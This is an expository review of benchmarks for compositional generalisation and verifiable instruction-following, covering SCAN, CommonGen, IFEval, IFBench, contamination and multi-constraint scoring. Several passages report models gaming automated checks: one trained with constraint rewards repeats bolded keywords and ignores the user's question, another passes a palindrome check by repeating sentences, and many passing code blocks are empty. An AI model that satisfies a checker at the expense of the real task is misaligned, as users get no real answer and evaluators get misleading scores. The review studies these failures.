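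Software for analysing sentences tends to work best in English, which could by itself produce such a result. But three people per language also rated 20 of the same model's sentences for common sense, and English again came out clearly ahead, with Spanish second. (The raters for Valencian were Catalan speakers.) Judgements by two language models broadly matched these ratings, and showed a smaller English advantage for EuroLLM and Salamandra, whose developers deliberately included other European languages in the training data.

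MULTICOM suggests that a model may also fail at this kind of task because it knows the language less well, even if it can combine ideas well enough. It is not strictly a test of compositional generalisation, since the researchers prompted the models without training them on the task and so had no held-out split. They left out Gemma with 9 billion parameters because it so often answered with something like computer code, which would have been no evidence about composition.

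### Training for diverse sentences

Most concept sets suit several scenes, but CommonGen's training data offers little variety. According to Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2026), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models*, 83% of its concept sets have fewer than two sentences. In March 2026 they introduced CommonSyn, a replacement written by language models. They built it as follows:

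1. They took two words from a CommonGen training set and had a model add one to three others that could belong to the same scene. From {bicycle, ride, street}, for example, it might keep "bicycle" and "ride" and add "path".
2. The model wrote sentences for the new set under three different prompts, and a filter removed any that lacked a required word.
3. A second model rated each sentence from 1 to 10 for grammar and plausibility, and they discarded those below 4.
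4. For each concept set, they kept the eight sentences that differed most from the others. The difference for sentence $i$ is one minus its average cosine similarity to the other $n-1$ sentences, where $e_i$ is a list of numbers that represents the sentence's meaning:
$$D_i = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$
5. They ranked all the remaining sentences by plausibility plus difference from the whole collection, and kept the top 83,184.

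Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned 11 models on CommonSyn and, for comparison, on CommonGen's own training data. They used GPT-4o to compare the outputs with human sentences. The results for two of the models show how different the effects could be:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full coverage | Win or tie | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Nothing further | 92.3% | 42.9% | 16.3 |
| | CommonGen | 88.6% | 32.5% | 31.2 |
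| | CommonSyn | 93.0% | 48.4% | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Nothing further | 86.7% | 31.9% | 14.7 |
| | CommonGen | 95.6% | 40.3% | 28.1 |
| | CommonSyn | 97.9% | 53.6% | 30.7 |

(Diversity is one minus the average similarity between a model's sentences for the same words, times 100.)

Diversity has little value if the sentences make no sense. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), the same three researchers had earlier tested measures of diversity by making models write deliberate nonsense that still contained all the required words. CommonSyn's gains are more convincing because plausibility also rose. That claim rests on GPT-4o's preferences, which agreed with people's 81.6% of the time.

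Surprisingly, training on CommonGen's own data made Qwen worse at CommonGen's test, on both coverage and plausibility. Qwen also still made the mistake that Lin and colleagues warned about. Without further training, it wrote in one sample that the dog threw the frisbee and then waited to catch it. After training on CommonGen, it wrote that a dog threw the frisbee for another dog. A person throws the frisbee in all four samples that Zhang and colleagues print from the CommonSyn version.

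Training on CommonGen may have taught models to imitate the style of its sentences more than it taught them a skill. When Zhang and colleagues asked a Llama model to explain why certain statements were absurd, training on CommonGen lowered its win or tie rate from 75.3% to 41.7%. One of the trained model's explanations began by describing an image when there was none, as one might expect from a model trained on photo captions.

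### The newest scores

Gemma scores higher than GPT-4 does on the 2024 leaderboard in both full coverage (97.9%) and win or tie rate (53.6%). The comparison is rough because the judge is a different model and Zhang and colleagues' overall score (52.5 for Gemma) leaves out parts of speech. Full coverage is now so close to the human 99% that the measure hardly separates good models.

Training with no obvious connection to the task can also raise a CommonGen score. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics problems, tic-tac-toe and simple matrix games, and its score rose from 26.38 to 46.73. Mathematics alone brought it to 35.18. Adding a third game, in which players talk about secret words, gave only 37.19, even though that game has the most to do with language. It seems unlikely that tic-tac-toe taught the model how dogs, people and frisbees go together.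 The model may have become more careful about what a prompt requires, but one combined score cannot show whether that happened. (Their scores are all whole-number fractions of 398, so they appear to count successful sentences and should not be compared directly with the leaderboard's products.)

The most recent work to use CommonGen, *SemMask* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports neither coverage nor plausibility. It uses CommonGen for diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a sentence in any order. It reports the order in which the words appear and the perplexity of the text, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict. The best model's perplexity was 21.7, compared with 24.6 for Llama 3 8B, so the model's sentences were slightly more predictable. Perplexity does not measure whether a sentence contains the required words, so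 a fluent sentence that left out "frisbee" could score just as well.

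## SCAN and CommonGen compared as measurements

Researchers use both SCAN and CommonGen to test compositional generalisation, but their designs differ in almost every way that affects what a score means.

| | SCAN | CommonGen |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Translate a command into actions | Write a sentence from given words |
| Absent from training | Depends on the split, for example every longer command with "jump" | Every pair of words in a test concept set |
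| Single words all in training? | Yes | No, 9% of test words are missing |
| What makes a combination right | A short list of exact rules | English grammar and everyday knowledge |
| Correct outputs per input | One | Many |
| Scoring | Exact match | Coverage, similarity to human sentences, judged plausibility |
| Possible shortcut | On the random split, memorising whole phrases and joining them | Recalling a familiar scene from pretraining |

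The most important difference is whether the training data contain what the test requires. SCAN's training data show what every word does, so a learner could in principle work out any test command from them. CommonGen's training captions may lack facts that a good test sentence depends on, such as that dogs can't throw, so a model has to learn these elsewhere.

Exact match suits a task with one right answer, but it can penalise differences unrelated to composition. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, ran several models on SCAN and similar datasets and had to correct for models that spaced their output differently or had no token for a required symbol. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, found that scores on COGS, a benchmark for translating sentences into logical formulas, depended strongly on irrelevant details of those formulas. CommonGen's partial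 scores avoid this problem, but each can rise without the others.

### Diagnosing three errors

Suppose a network has learned "jump" and "run twice" but gets "jump twice" wrong. The task involves neither everyday knowledge nor a directive, so the error points to recombination, at least in a broad sense that includes failing to treat "jump" as a verb. Exact match scores any wrong answer as zero, but the answer itself may show more about what went wrong. JUMP would suggest that "twice" had no effect on the new verb, whereas RUN RUN would suggest that the network had learned the pattern for "twice" but filled it with the wrong action.

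"A dog throws a frisbee" is a different sort of error, because it combines the words grammatically and fails only on plausibility. One could ask the model whether dogs can throw frisbees, to find out whether it lacked the fact or did not use it. An answer of no suggests that it had the fact but did not use it, which is closer to a failure of composition.

Some CommonGen errors look more like SCAN's, because the models used the right words but put them in the wrong relations. For {hand, sink, soap, wash}, Lin and colleagues report that GPT-2 and another model connected "hand", "wash" and "soap" wrongly, while a third produced "a sink of soaps".

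An omitted word is the hardest error to interpret, since it may be a failure of composition or of compliance. Asking the model to repeat the given words would help distinguish the two. If it also omits a word when repeating them, the problem is probably compliance. If it repeats them all but omits one when it writes a sentence, composition is the more likely cause, although a longer task also gives a model more chances to lose track of a requirement.

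### What pretraining does to a held-out split

These diagnoses assume that the tested combination is new to the model. For a pretrained model, that is doubtful on both benchmarks.

CommonGen guarantees only that its test combinations are absent from its own training set. The concept sets come from published captions, so the words in each test concept set had already appeared together in at least one caption, which may be in the web text used to pretrain a model. Because the reference sentences were newly written, a model cannot recite them from its pretraining data, but the word combinations are still not new.

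SCAN's commands use common English words, so a pretrained model's training data surely includes "jump" in many longer phrases, although rarely translated into SCAN's action symbols. Lake and Baroni also put the dataset online, so later models may have been trained on the answers.

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky measured the effect of earlier exposure to words in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (2022). They used COGS, which restricts certain words to one position in training. "Hedgehog", for instance, appears in training only as part of a subject ("The hedgehog saw the cat"), and the test uses it as an object. That use is new to a network trained from scratch, but the pretraining data for T5, the pretrained model in their experiments, almost certainly included it.

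They replaced the restricted words in two ways and fine-tuned T5 on the altered data. In one version, the replacements were invented strings such as "bahufowu", after a check that the strings were absent from T5's pretraining text. T5 splits such a string into smaller pieces already in its vocabulary. In the other version, each word became a new token with its own embedding, the list of numbers by which a network represents a token. As a control, they tested the restricted words in positions where those words had already appeared in training.

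| Form of the restricted words | Full generalisation test | Restricted word in a new position | Restricted word in a familiar position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English words | 83.3% | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| Invented strings (four types) | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New embeddings, random starting values | 32.3% | 36.8% | 79.3% |
| New embeddings, average of existing ones | 6.0% | 7.0% | 37.9% |

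Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated T5's compositional generalisation, by 14 to 19 points judging from the strings and by about 51 points judging from the better of the two results with new embeddings.

In the control for the first of these figures, T5 did at least as well with invented strings in new positions as in familiar ones. Its lower score therefore seems to come from difficulty with strange words rather than with moving them to a new position. With new embeddings that had random starting values, accuracy fell by more than 40 points from familiar to new positions, which is a failure to recombine.

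The low scores may have another cause besides the loss of an unfair advantage. When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller T5, a version with no pretraining scored 74.9% with new embeddings, while the fully pretrained version scored 27.9%, so pretraining had made the network worse at using a completely new token. Perhaps a new embedding fits badly into a network that has adapted to its existing ones. If so, the lowest scores show how fragile T5's generalisation is, but they are not a fair estimate of what it can do with an ordinary unfamiliar word. Kim and colleagues consider invented strings sufficient for testing that ability. A system that really worked with symbols would score about the same whatever form the words took, but T5's scores clearly varied.

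Sun and colleagues extended the test to SCAN's "turn left" split and to GeoQuery, a set of geography questions that a model translates into database queries. Replacing words with invented strings sharply lowered the scores of pretrained models but not those of networks trained from scratch.

Familiar words can't fully explain the benefits of pretraining, however. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining only on text in other languages, or even only on computer code, also substantially improved generalisation on SCAN and COGS. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made it worse. The models pretrained on other languages or code had not learned the benchmarks' English words in advance, so they must have gained something more general. Replacing words doesn't always matter, either. *Exploring Continual Learning of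 Compositional Generalization in NLI* (2024) describes a task about what one sentence implies about another, in which replacing verbs such as "manage" with invented ones left the pattern of results much the same.

### Newer work on what counts as unseen

Invented words have become a common precaution against memorised answers. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses them in all its experiments. But they may not stay new to a model for long. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which tests models on made-up language rules, reports that ChatGPT appeared to recall fragments of one rule weeks after a pilot study.

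Removing copies of a benchmark from the training data may not help much either. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the open training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, and for 76% of the CodeForces problems they checked. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

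Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, even though the training data contained no duplicates of the second half. Accuracy did not rise on a related benchmark, but Olmo 3 scored near chance there and might have shown little improvement anyway. They did not study SCAN or CommonGen. If the same effect occurs with SCAN, a model trained on part of the published data could do better on the rest without becoming better at composition in general.

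Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call the problem "combination leakage" and propose a test with no held-out split. They give a model all 16 examples of a mapping from four-letter strings to small grids, in which each letter controls four cells, and ask it to write a program that reproduces the mapping. The program can be short if it captures the role of each letter; otherwise it has to list the examples. The score runs from 0 for a plain list to 100 for the shortest rules, with deductions for errors.

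o3-mini scored 95.7 when each letter controlled one row, but only 0.7 when each letter controlled four randomly chosen cells. Its programs still got nearly all 16 examples right in the second case, but they were almost as long as a full list of cases. A test that checked only the outputs would have missed this difference. The method is also ambiguous, because a list of cases is a working program, and a model may write one because it is the easiest way to do what the prompt requires. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

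A new combination of operations can also have the same overall effect as one seen in training. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple operations to strings, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. When the test contained only sequences whose overall function was absent from training, networks trained only on final answers scored close to zero. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that many earlier successes of such networks may come from functions shared between training and test, and that a test combination should count as unseen only if its overall function is new. Their hardest test also excluded loosely similar functions, because they treated two sequences as equivalent if they agreed on as few as 1% of inputs.

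The idea helps explain a puzzle in the 2018 results. A SCAN command has no separate string to operate on, so the nearest parallel is two commands with the same output. "Turn left twice" has the same output as "turn opposite left", which stayed in the training data when Lake and Baroni held out "turn left". "Turn left" and "turn left thrice" have no such substitute, because all other phrases that produce only left turns produce an even number of them.

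By a count from the grammar, 399 of the 1,208 test commands contain "turn left" only in the form "turn left twice", so each has a training command with an identical output. None of the network's 45 errors fell in this group, though about 15 would have if the errors had been spread evenly. The matching outputs are probably why the network could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". It still got about 94% of the other 809 commands right, so familiar outputs do not explain most of its success.

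The random split has much more overlap of this kind. Every command of the form "*x* and *y*" has the same output as "*y* after *x*", and because 80% of commands are in training, about 80% of test commands of either form have their partner there. The "jump" split has no such overlap, because JUMP occurs in training only as the output for "jump" alone. For networks trained from scratch, the "jump" split remains a good test even under the stricter definition.

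### How far compositionality benchmarks agree

If several benchmarks measure the same ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Sun and colleagues tested this with SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider, a dataset in which a model turns English questions into database queries. They did not include CommonGen. They ran six types of model on 18 splits of the four datasets. T5 and BART were pretrained, while two LSTMs, a transformer and a network designed for composition were trained from scratch.

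They measured the agreement between two splits by Kendall's rank correlation, which compares models two at a time:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked in opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 1 means two rankings are identical, and unrelated rankings would average 0. The average between different splits was 0.22, which means two splits ranked a pair of models in the same order about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, the threshold Sun and colleagues set for high agreement. Training noise explains only some of the disagreement, because a split compared with itself across different training runs averaged 0.76.

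Agreement can be low even between splits that test the same aspect of composition. All four datasets have a split that tests longer examples than those in training, yet agreement between these splits averaged only 0.16. Across the whole study, different splits of the same dataset agreed slightly better (0.38) than the same kind of split applied to different datasets (0.32). So a model's rank depends at least as much on the dataset as on the kind of generalisation tested. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts likewise argue that the large differences between scores on two COGS tasks reflect deep differences between the tasks.

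SCAN's results agreed least with those of the other datasets. On its "jump" split, T5 scored 95.0% and BART 0.4%, although their scores on COGS's generalisation test were close (82.9% and 78.6%). The four networks trained from scratch also scored below 1% on "jump", so the ranking of the models other than T5 on that split is close to arbitrary. Sun and colleagues tested whether very high or very low scores explained poor agreement in general, but found no relation between a pair's average score and its agreement.

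Even replacing SCAN's words with invented strings, while keeping its rules, changed the ranking. Results on the original "turn left" split correlated at only 0.29 and 0.23 with results on the invented-string versions. Scores on this split vary a lot between training runs, which may explain part of the difference.

With six models, any single correlation is rough, but the overall result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat a SCAN score as a measure of compositional generalisation in general. It also gives little reason to expect SCAN and CommonGen to agree. T5-Large and BART were nearly level on CommonGen in 2020, whereas on "jump" T5 and BART were almost 95 points apart. (The versions may have differed in size, which mattered on CommonGen, where T5-Base did much worse than T5-Large.)

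### Is CommonGen a test of composition?

Lin and colleagues have good reasons to call CommonGen a test of compositional generalisation. To write a sentence about a pear, a basket and a tree, a model has to decide who does what to which object, because the concept set doesn't specify this. Known associations between the words are seldom enough. In ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, about 60% of CommonGen's five-word sets have at most one directly linked pair out of ten. Yet in nearly half of the sets, almost every pair is connected through one intermediate concept. A writer often has to find such a link and build the sentence around it, and it seems fair to call that composing.

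One could add that people rarely combine words without drawing on what they know about the world, so a test that excludes such knowledge, as SCAN does, may miss much of what matters in ordinary language. The results of Sun and colleagues give this some support, since splits of datasets written by people agreed with each other fairly well (0.54) but hardly at all with splits of artificial datasets (0.19).

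The case against CommonGen as a test of compositional generalisation concerns generalisation more than composition, because a pretrained model may already have seen the test pairs. CommonGen also has no matching test set of familiar pairs, so nobody can tell from its scores how much harder the new pairs are. With SCAN, Lake and Baroni could compare a network's score on the random split with its score on "jump" and attribute most of the difference to what they had held out.

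Everyday knowledge is also hard to separate from composition in CommonGen scores. Lin and colleagues used models trained on CommonGen to write a sentence for each possible answer to questions in CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. They then gave these sentences to another model as extra context, and the best reported result rose from 76.9% to 78.4%. This small gain suggests that CommonGen and CommonsenseQA draw on some of the same knowledge, but it is not evidence that training on CommonGen helps models handle new combinations.

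The case against using CommonGen to measure compositional generalisation is stronger for pretrained models. A pretrained model may have read about the same scene many times, so a good sentence is weak evidence that it can generalise this way. A sentence with its parts in the wrong relations is still evidence of a failure to compose.

A better comparison would be between a model's CommonGen scores on word combinations that are common in its training data and its scores on rare ones, keeping the number of words the same. Researchers could do this with a model whose training data are public, such as Olmo 3. Peng, Uselis and colleagues made a similar comparison for models that match images with text, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*. On artificial data, they tested the models on combinations seen and not seen in training, and accuracy fell steadily as the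 combinations became less familiar. For real benchmarks, they used overlap with the image captions in COCO, which is also a source of CommonGen's concept sets, as a rough measure of earlier exposure.

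## Machine-checked instructions: one constraint and many at once

SCAN and CommonGen test composition and involve instruction-following only incidentally. Benchmarks made of verifiable constraints, which are instructions whose fulfilment a program can check, test instruction-following directly. Scoring requires no reference answer or judge, so fluency can't inflate the score, but the score also doesn't measure the response's overall quality.

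### IFEval and COLLIE

The best-known of these benchmarks is IFEval, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues' *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It has 25 types of constraint, such as using no commas, writing at least a given number of words or ending with an exact phrase. Each of its 541 prompts combines an ordinary request with one to three of these constraints. Zhou and colleagues left out directives such as "write with a funny tone", because it is unclear what would count as following them.

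Even a simple check can wrongly reject a response. If a prompt requires the ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts it in bold, a plain text comparison fails because of the formatting symbols. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score and a loose one, which also accepts a response if it passes after the program removes formatting symbols or the first or last line. The loose score can wrongly accept a response, for instance when removing a line brings an overlong one under its word limit.

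On the strict score, GPT-4 satisfied 83.57% of individual constraints but every constraint in only 76.89% of prompts. CommonGen's mean coverage and full coverage differ in the same way.

COLLIE, introduced by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COLLIE*, builds constraints from a small grammar. A basic constraint fixes how often something occurs in the text or what stands at a certain position. For example, this one requires the text $\xi$ to contain the word "soft" at least once:

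$$\text{count}(\xi, \text{word}, \text{"soft"}) > 0$$

Yao and colleagues used "and" and "or" to combine basic constraints into 13 larger structures, from which they made 2,080 test items. They took the required words and numbers from real text so that each item has at least one natural answer. GPT-4 averaged 50.9%. It always began a sentence with a given word when required, but ended one with a given word only 40–60% of the time. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the model writes from left to right and has to build a sentence that leads to the required last word.

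Yao and colleagues call these constraints compositional, meaning only that they are combined logically. COLLIE has no held-out split, so a score on it does not show how a model handles combinations missing from its training.

### Required keywords without a plausible scene

One IFEval directive is to include given keywords in the response, and one COLLIE constraint is to write a sentence that includes, say, "soft", "beach" and "math". The COLLIE task is nearly the same as CommonGen's, and its check is nearly the same as testing for full coverage on CommonGen, except that COLLIE requires the exact words and CommonGen accepts any inflected form. COLLIE also doesn't require the sentence to describe a plausible scene. "Soft beach math." would presumably pass its check, but on CommonGen it would get full marks for coverage and very low scores on every other measure.

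Models do very well without that demand. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on 36 types of constraint. When a list of required words was the only constraint, the models included all of them 98% of the time. Vasileva also wrote some impossible prompts that required a word and banned one of its letters. The models kept the word in at least 73% of cases and avoided the letter in at most 7%.

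These figures are not directly comparable with CommonGen's, because an essay on renewable energy has plenty of room for "solar", "carbon" and "wind", while a CommonGen sentence is short and has no given topic. But if the same model reliably included required words in an essay and dropped one from a CommonGen sentence, difficulty building the scene would explain the omission better than a failure to follow the instruction.

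### IFBench and constraint types left out of training

By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had been fitted to IFEval's 25 types of constraint, since some developers generated training data from that list. They wrote a new benchmark, IFBench, with 58 other types and 300 prompts, each with one or two constraints. One of the new types requires a response to contain two statements for every question in it. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

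The drop alone doesn't establish overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose challenging constraints. Their training experiments are better evidence. In one, they trained a model on IFEval's own constraint types but with different numbers. For example, the limit on sentences was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. This model consistently scored lower than one trained on the test's range, while a model trained on a wider range that included the test's did about as well as the latter or better. The design is close to a SCAN split, with familiar directives and unfamiliar values. They also left whole categories of constraint out of training. IFEval scores fell most without the length or keyword constraints and hardly changed without those on capital letters or format, so some categories evidently need less direct practice than others.

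Pyatkin and colleagues then tried to improve performance on unseen types by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards:

1. They append one or more constraints to an ordinary request, drawing on IFEval's types and 29 new ones that do not occur in IFBench.
2. The model writes 16 responses.
3. A program checks every constraint, and each response earns a reward that depends on which ones it satisfies.
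4. Training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely.

The table gives the results for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval 2 is a test of general response quality.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| With rewards for constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| With rewards for constraints and quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

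The 19-point gain on IFBench is real generalisation to new types of directive, but the training can also make a model ignore the question. In one example, a model trained this way was asked what price would maximise a flower shop's profit. The prompt also required the word "interview" five times, four other keywords, six highlighted passages and at least 972 words. The model met every keyword requirement by repeating the five words in bold, over and over, but never mentioned the shop.

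To prevent this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a bonus for responses that a second model rated highly, and a penalty for the others. Quality recovered, but most of the gain on IFBench disappeared. Part of that gain may have come from meeting the constraints at the expense of the request, though the training run with the bonus may also have been shorter.

A comparison of training methods also shows how much easier it is to improve on known types of constraint than on new ones. Pyatkin and colleagues used the same prompts to train one copy of Tülu by reinforcement learning and another on pairs of good and bad responses. The reinforcement learning copy scored 10 points higher on IFEval (89.7 to 79.7) but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6 to 29.3).

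Scores on IFBench have since risen a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* puts Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. On 300 prompts, the margin of error at this level is about four points, so the three are effectively tied. The strongest models of late 2026 are not among them and may well do better. It is hard to say how much of the rise comes from generalisation, because the 58 types have been public since July 2025 and developers can train on them, as they did on IFEval's.

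Benchmarks of this kind seem to rank models similarly. *ComplexIF* (November 2026) tests conversations with several turns and many constraints. Seven open models had ComplexIF scores that were only 46–67% of their IFBench scores, but the two rankings had a correlation between 0.82 and 0.96, depending on how IFBench is scored. Sun and colleagues found much weaker agreement among tests of compositional generalisation, although seven models is a small sample and their study used a different measure of correlation.

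### One to twelve constraints in a prompt

IFEval and IFBench have at most three constraints per prompt. Vasileva's benchmark varies the number, $k$, from 1 to 12. In a typical prompt with four constraints, the model must write a short essay about renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses only words of one to eight letters and includes three given words. A program picks the constraints at random and discards any set it can prove contradictory. It discards about a third of the sets with four constraints and 98% of those with twelve.

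Vasileva reports two rates. For $m$ prompts with $k$ constraints each, let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the response to prompt $i$ satisfies constraint $j$, and 0 if not:

$$\text{per-constraint rate} = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij} \qquad \text{all-constraints rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}$$

The product is 1 only if every constraint holds. (FollowBench, one of the benchmarks in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), has a similar pair, the soft and hard satisfaction rates.)

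| Model | Per-constraint rate, all prompts | All-constraints rate, all prompts | Per-constraint rate, $k=1$ | Per-constraint rate, $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 98.4% | 80.2% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% | 49.6% | 78.9% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 90.5% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 55.6% | 31.6% | 80.3% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.4% | 22.4% | 80.8% | 12.1% |
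| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 62.4% | 43.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 7.2% | 48.4% | 14.7% |

GPT-5.5 was clearly the best of the 15 models. Its 64.2% is an average over prompts with one to twelve constraints (about five on average), so it isn't the success rate for any particular number of constraints. GPT-5.5's all-constraints rate first fell below half at seven constraints. For 12 of the 15 models, this happened at three or fewer.

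Compliance fell far more for some constraints than for others. Models wrote the required number of sentences every time when that was the only constraint, but only 54% of the time over all prompts. The rate fell from 98% to 80% for including required words, and from 98% to 90% for avoiding a given word. Vasileva finds that models do worst on constraints that require them to keep track of something throughout the response, such as a running count.

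The checks can pass poor responses and reject good ones. Among responses that passed the directive to include code blocks, 82% had empty blocks. When a directive required sentence lengths to form a palindrome, Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end, whereas Claude 4.7 Opus wrote new sentences and failed because it miscounted by one word. In a sample of failures on an ordering puzzle, about 27% were correct lists in a format the checking program couldn't read.

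### Eight constraints: 0.1% expected, 5.7% observed

Averaged over the 15 models, the per-constraint rate falls smoothly:

$$\text{rate}(k) = 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each added constraint lowers the rate to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the curve to prompts with up to eight constraints, and its predictions for nine to twelve constraints were within 0.2 points of the actual averages. Individual models follow the curve less closely. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from 78.9% at one constraint to 84.8% at three, then fell to 26.5% at eleven.

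For eight constraints, the curve gives a success rate of about 41% for each one (72.0% × 0.922⁷). The models satisfied all eight 5.7% of the time, which doesn't fit Vasileva's argument that constraints fail almost independently of one another. If they did, the chance of satisfying all eight would be roughly the product of the separate rates, 0.41⁸, or about 0.08%. Independent constraints would each have to succeed about 70% of the time to give 5.7%.

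Some of this gap comes from pooling unequal models. A strong model adds far more joint successes than a weak one loses, so the average of the models' success rates each raised to the eighth power is higher than the eighth power of their average rate. GPT-5.5's 80.2% gives about 17%, while Llama 3.1 405B's 43.0% gives about 0.1%. The average over all 15 models is 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three-quarters of it. This average is roughly 20 times the first estimate but only about a quarter of what Vasileva observed.

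Models tend to find the same constraints hard. In *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of coding agents, each model's success rates across 242 rules correlated with the group's at 0.80 on average. But mixing easy and hard constraints does not raise the expected joint rate if prompts draw them at random. The rate rises only if easy constraints tend to land in the same prompt. That could happen here, because the program discards about 82% of the sets it draws at eight constraints, and the remaining sets may lean towards easier combinations.

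Correlated failures are the remaining explanation, and Vasileva measured them directly with $\varphi$, which is 0 when two constraints fail independently and 1 when they always pass or fail together. Across 601 pairs, $\varphi$ averaged only 0.067. It was highest, around 0.5, for pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both the directive on sentence count and the one to spell a word with the sentences' first letters.

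With eight constraints, which form 28 pairs, an average correlation of 0.067 could raise the expected joint rate from 1.5% to about 2.7%. This estimate assumes that each model keeps its own rate at eight constraints, that prompts vary in difficulty just enough to produce this correlation between every pair, and that the difficulty follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for such variation. The published average probably understates the relevant correlation, because Vasileva took the median across models for each pair, and a median is little affected by the few models whose responses tend to fail as a whole.

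Failures cluster even within a single model, where pooling across models can't explain the result. When GPT-5.5 was given six constraints, it satisfied each one 85.8% of the time on average, so if failures were independent it would satisfy all six about 40% of the time. Its all-constraints rate first fell below 50% at seven constraints, so it satisfied all six at least half the time. For Claude 4.7 Opus at five constraints, independent failures would give a rate of 33%, but the actual rate was at least 50%.

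Vasileva reports that models satisfy all the constraints in a prompt more often than independence predicts, and regards the excess as an artefact of the base rates. That must be right for short prompts. The excess is 26 points with just one constraint, where there is no other constraint to correlate with, so the prediction evidently uses rates averaged over longer prompts too. At eight constraints, however, the per-constraint rate is close to the overall average, and the excess is still about four points. Near independence is a fair description of a typical pair of constraints in a typical model, but a poor basis for predicting how often a model will satisfy eight at once.

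### Missing answer tags

One source of clustering has little to do with the constraints. Models had to put their final response between two tags, and the program checked only the text between them. If the tags were missing, it checked everything the model had written, including any reasoning. Twelve models used the tags at least 90% of the time, but DeepSeek V4 Pro used them only 73%, Kimi K2.6 67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 47%.

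A page of reasoning will break most constraints on length, format and vocabulary at once. This explains why DeepSeek's per-constraint and all-constraints rates are both 22.4%. With about five constraints per prompt, independent failures would make the all-constraints rate much lower. Gemini's two rates are nearly equal for the same reason, so Vasileva does not treat either model's result as a sign of special skill at combining constraints.

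All-or-nothing responses like these could account for much of the remaining gap at eight constraints. If all the constraints that Gemini satisfied at that level came from responses that met all eight, its joint rate would be 30.2%, which would add two points to the average over 15 models. DeepSeek could add another 0.8 points. These are upper limits, but if the constraints were independent, both models' joint rates would be close to zero. Refusals have a similar effect, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the possible prompts that they failed.

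The tags do not explain the decline, which is still large without the three models that often omitted them. Without those models, the average per-constraint rate falls from 70.1% at one constraint to 46.3% at eight, compared with a fall from 70.7% to 40.8% when they are included.

Limits on response length also affect scores, because a model that reasons at length may run out of tokens before it finishes. Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. With a higher limit, DeepSeek first fell below half at five constraints instead of three. Most of the other models had only the lower limit, so their scores may understate what they could do.

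### Composition or accumulated error?

Vasileva calls the task compositional and describes the collapse as pure accumulation, meaning that many small chances of failure add up. But for GPT-5.5, the best model, most of the loss comes from each constraint becoming harder to satisfy alongside others. GPT-5.5 satisfied single constraints 98.4% of the time, and at that rate it would satisfy all of eight independent constraints about 88% of the time. Accumulation alone would leave the per-constraint rate unchanged, but with eight constraints it fell to 80.2%. Harder constraints in the longer prompts are an unlikely cause, because Vasileva found no significant difference in the constraints' average difficulty across values of $k$.

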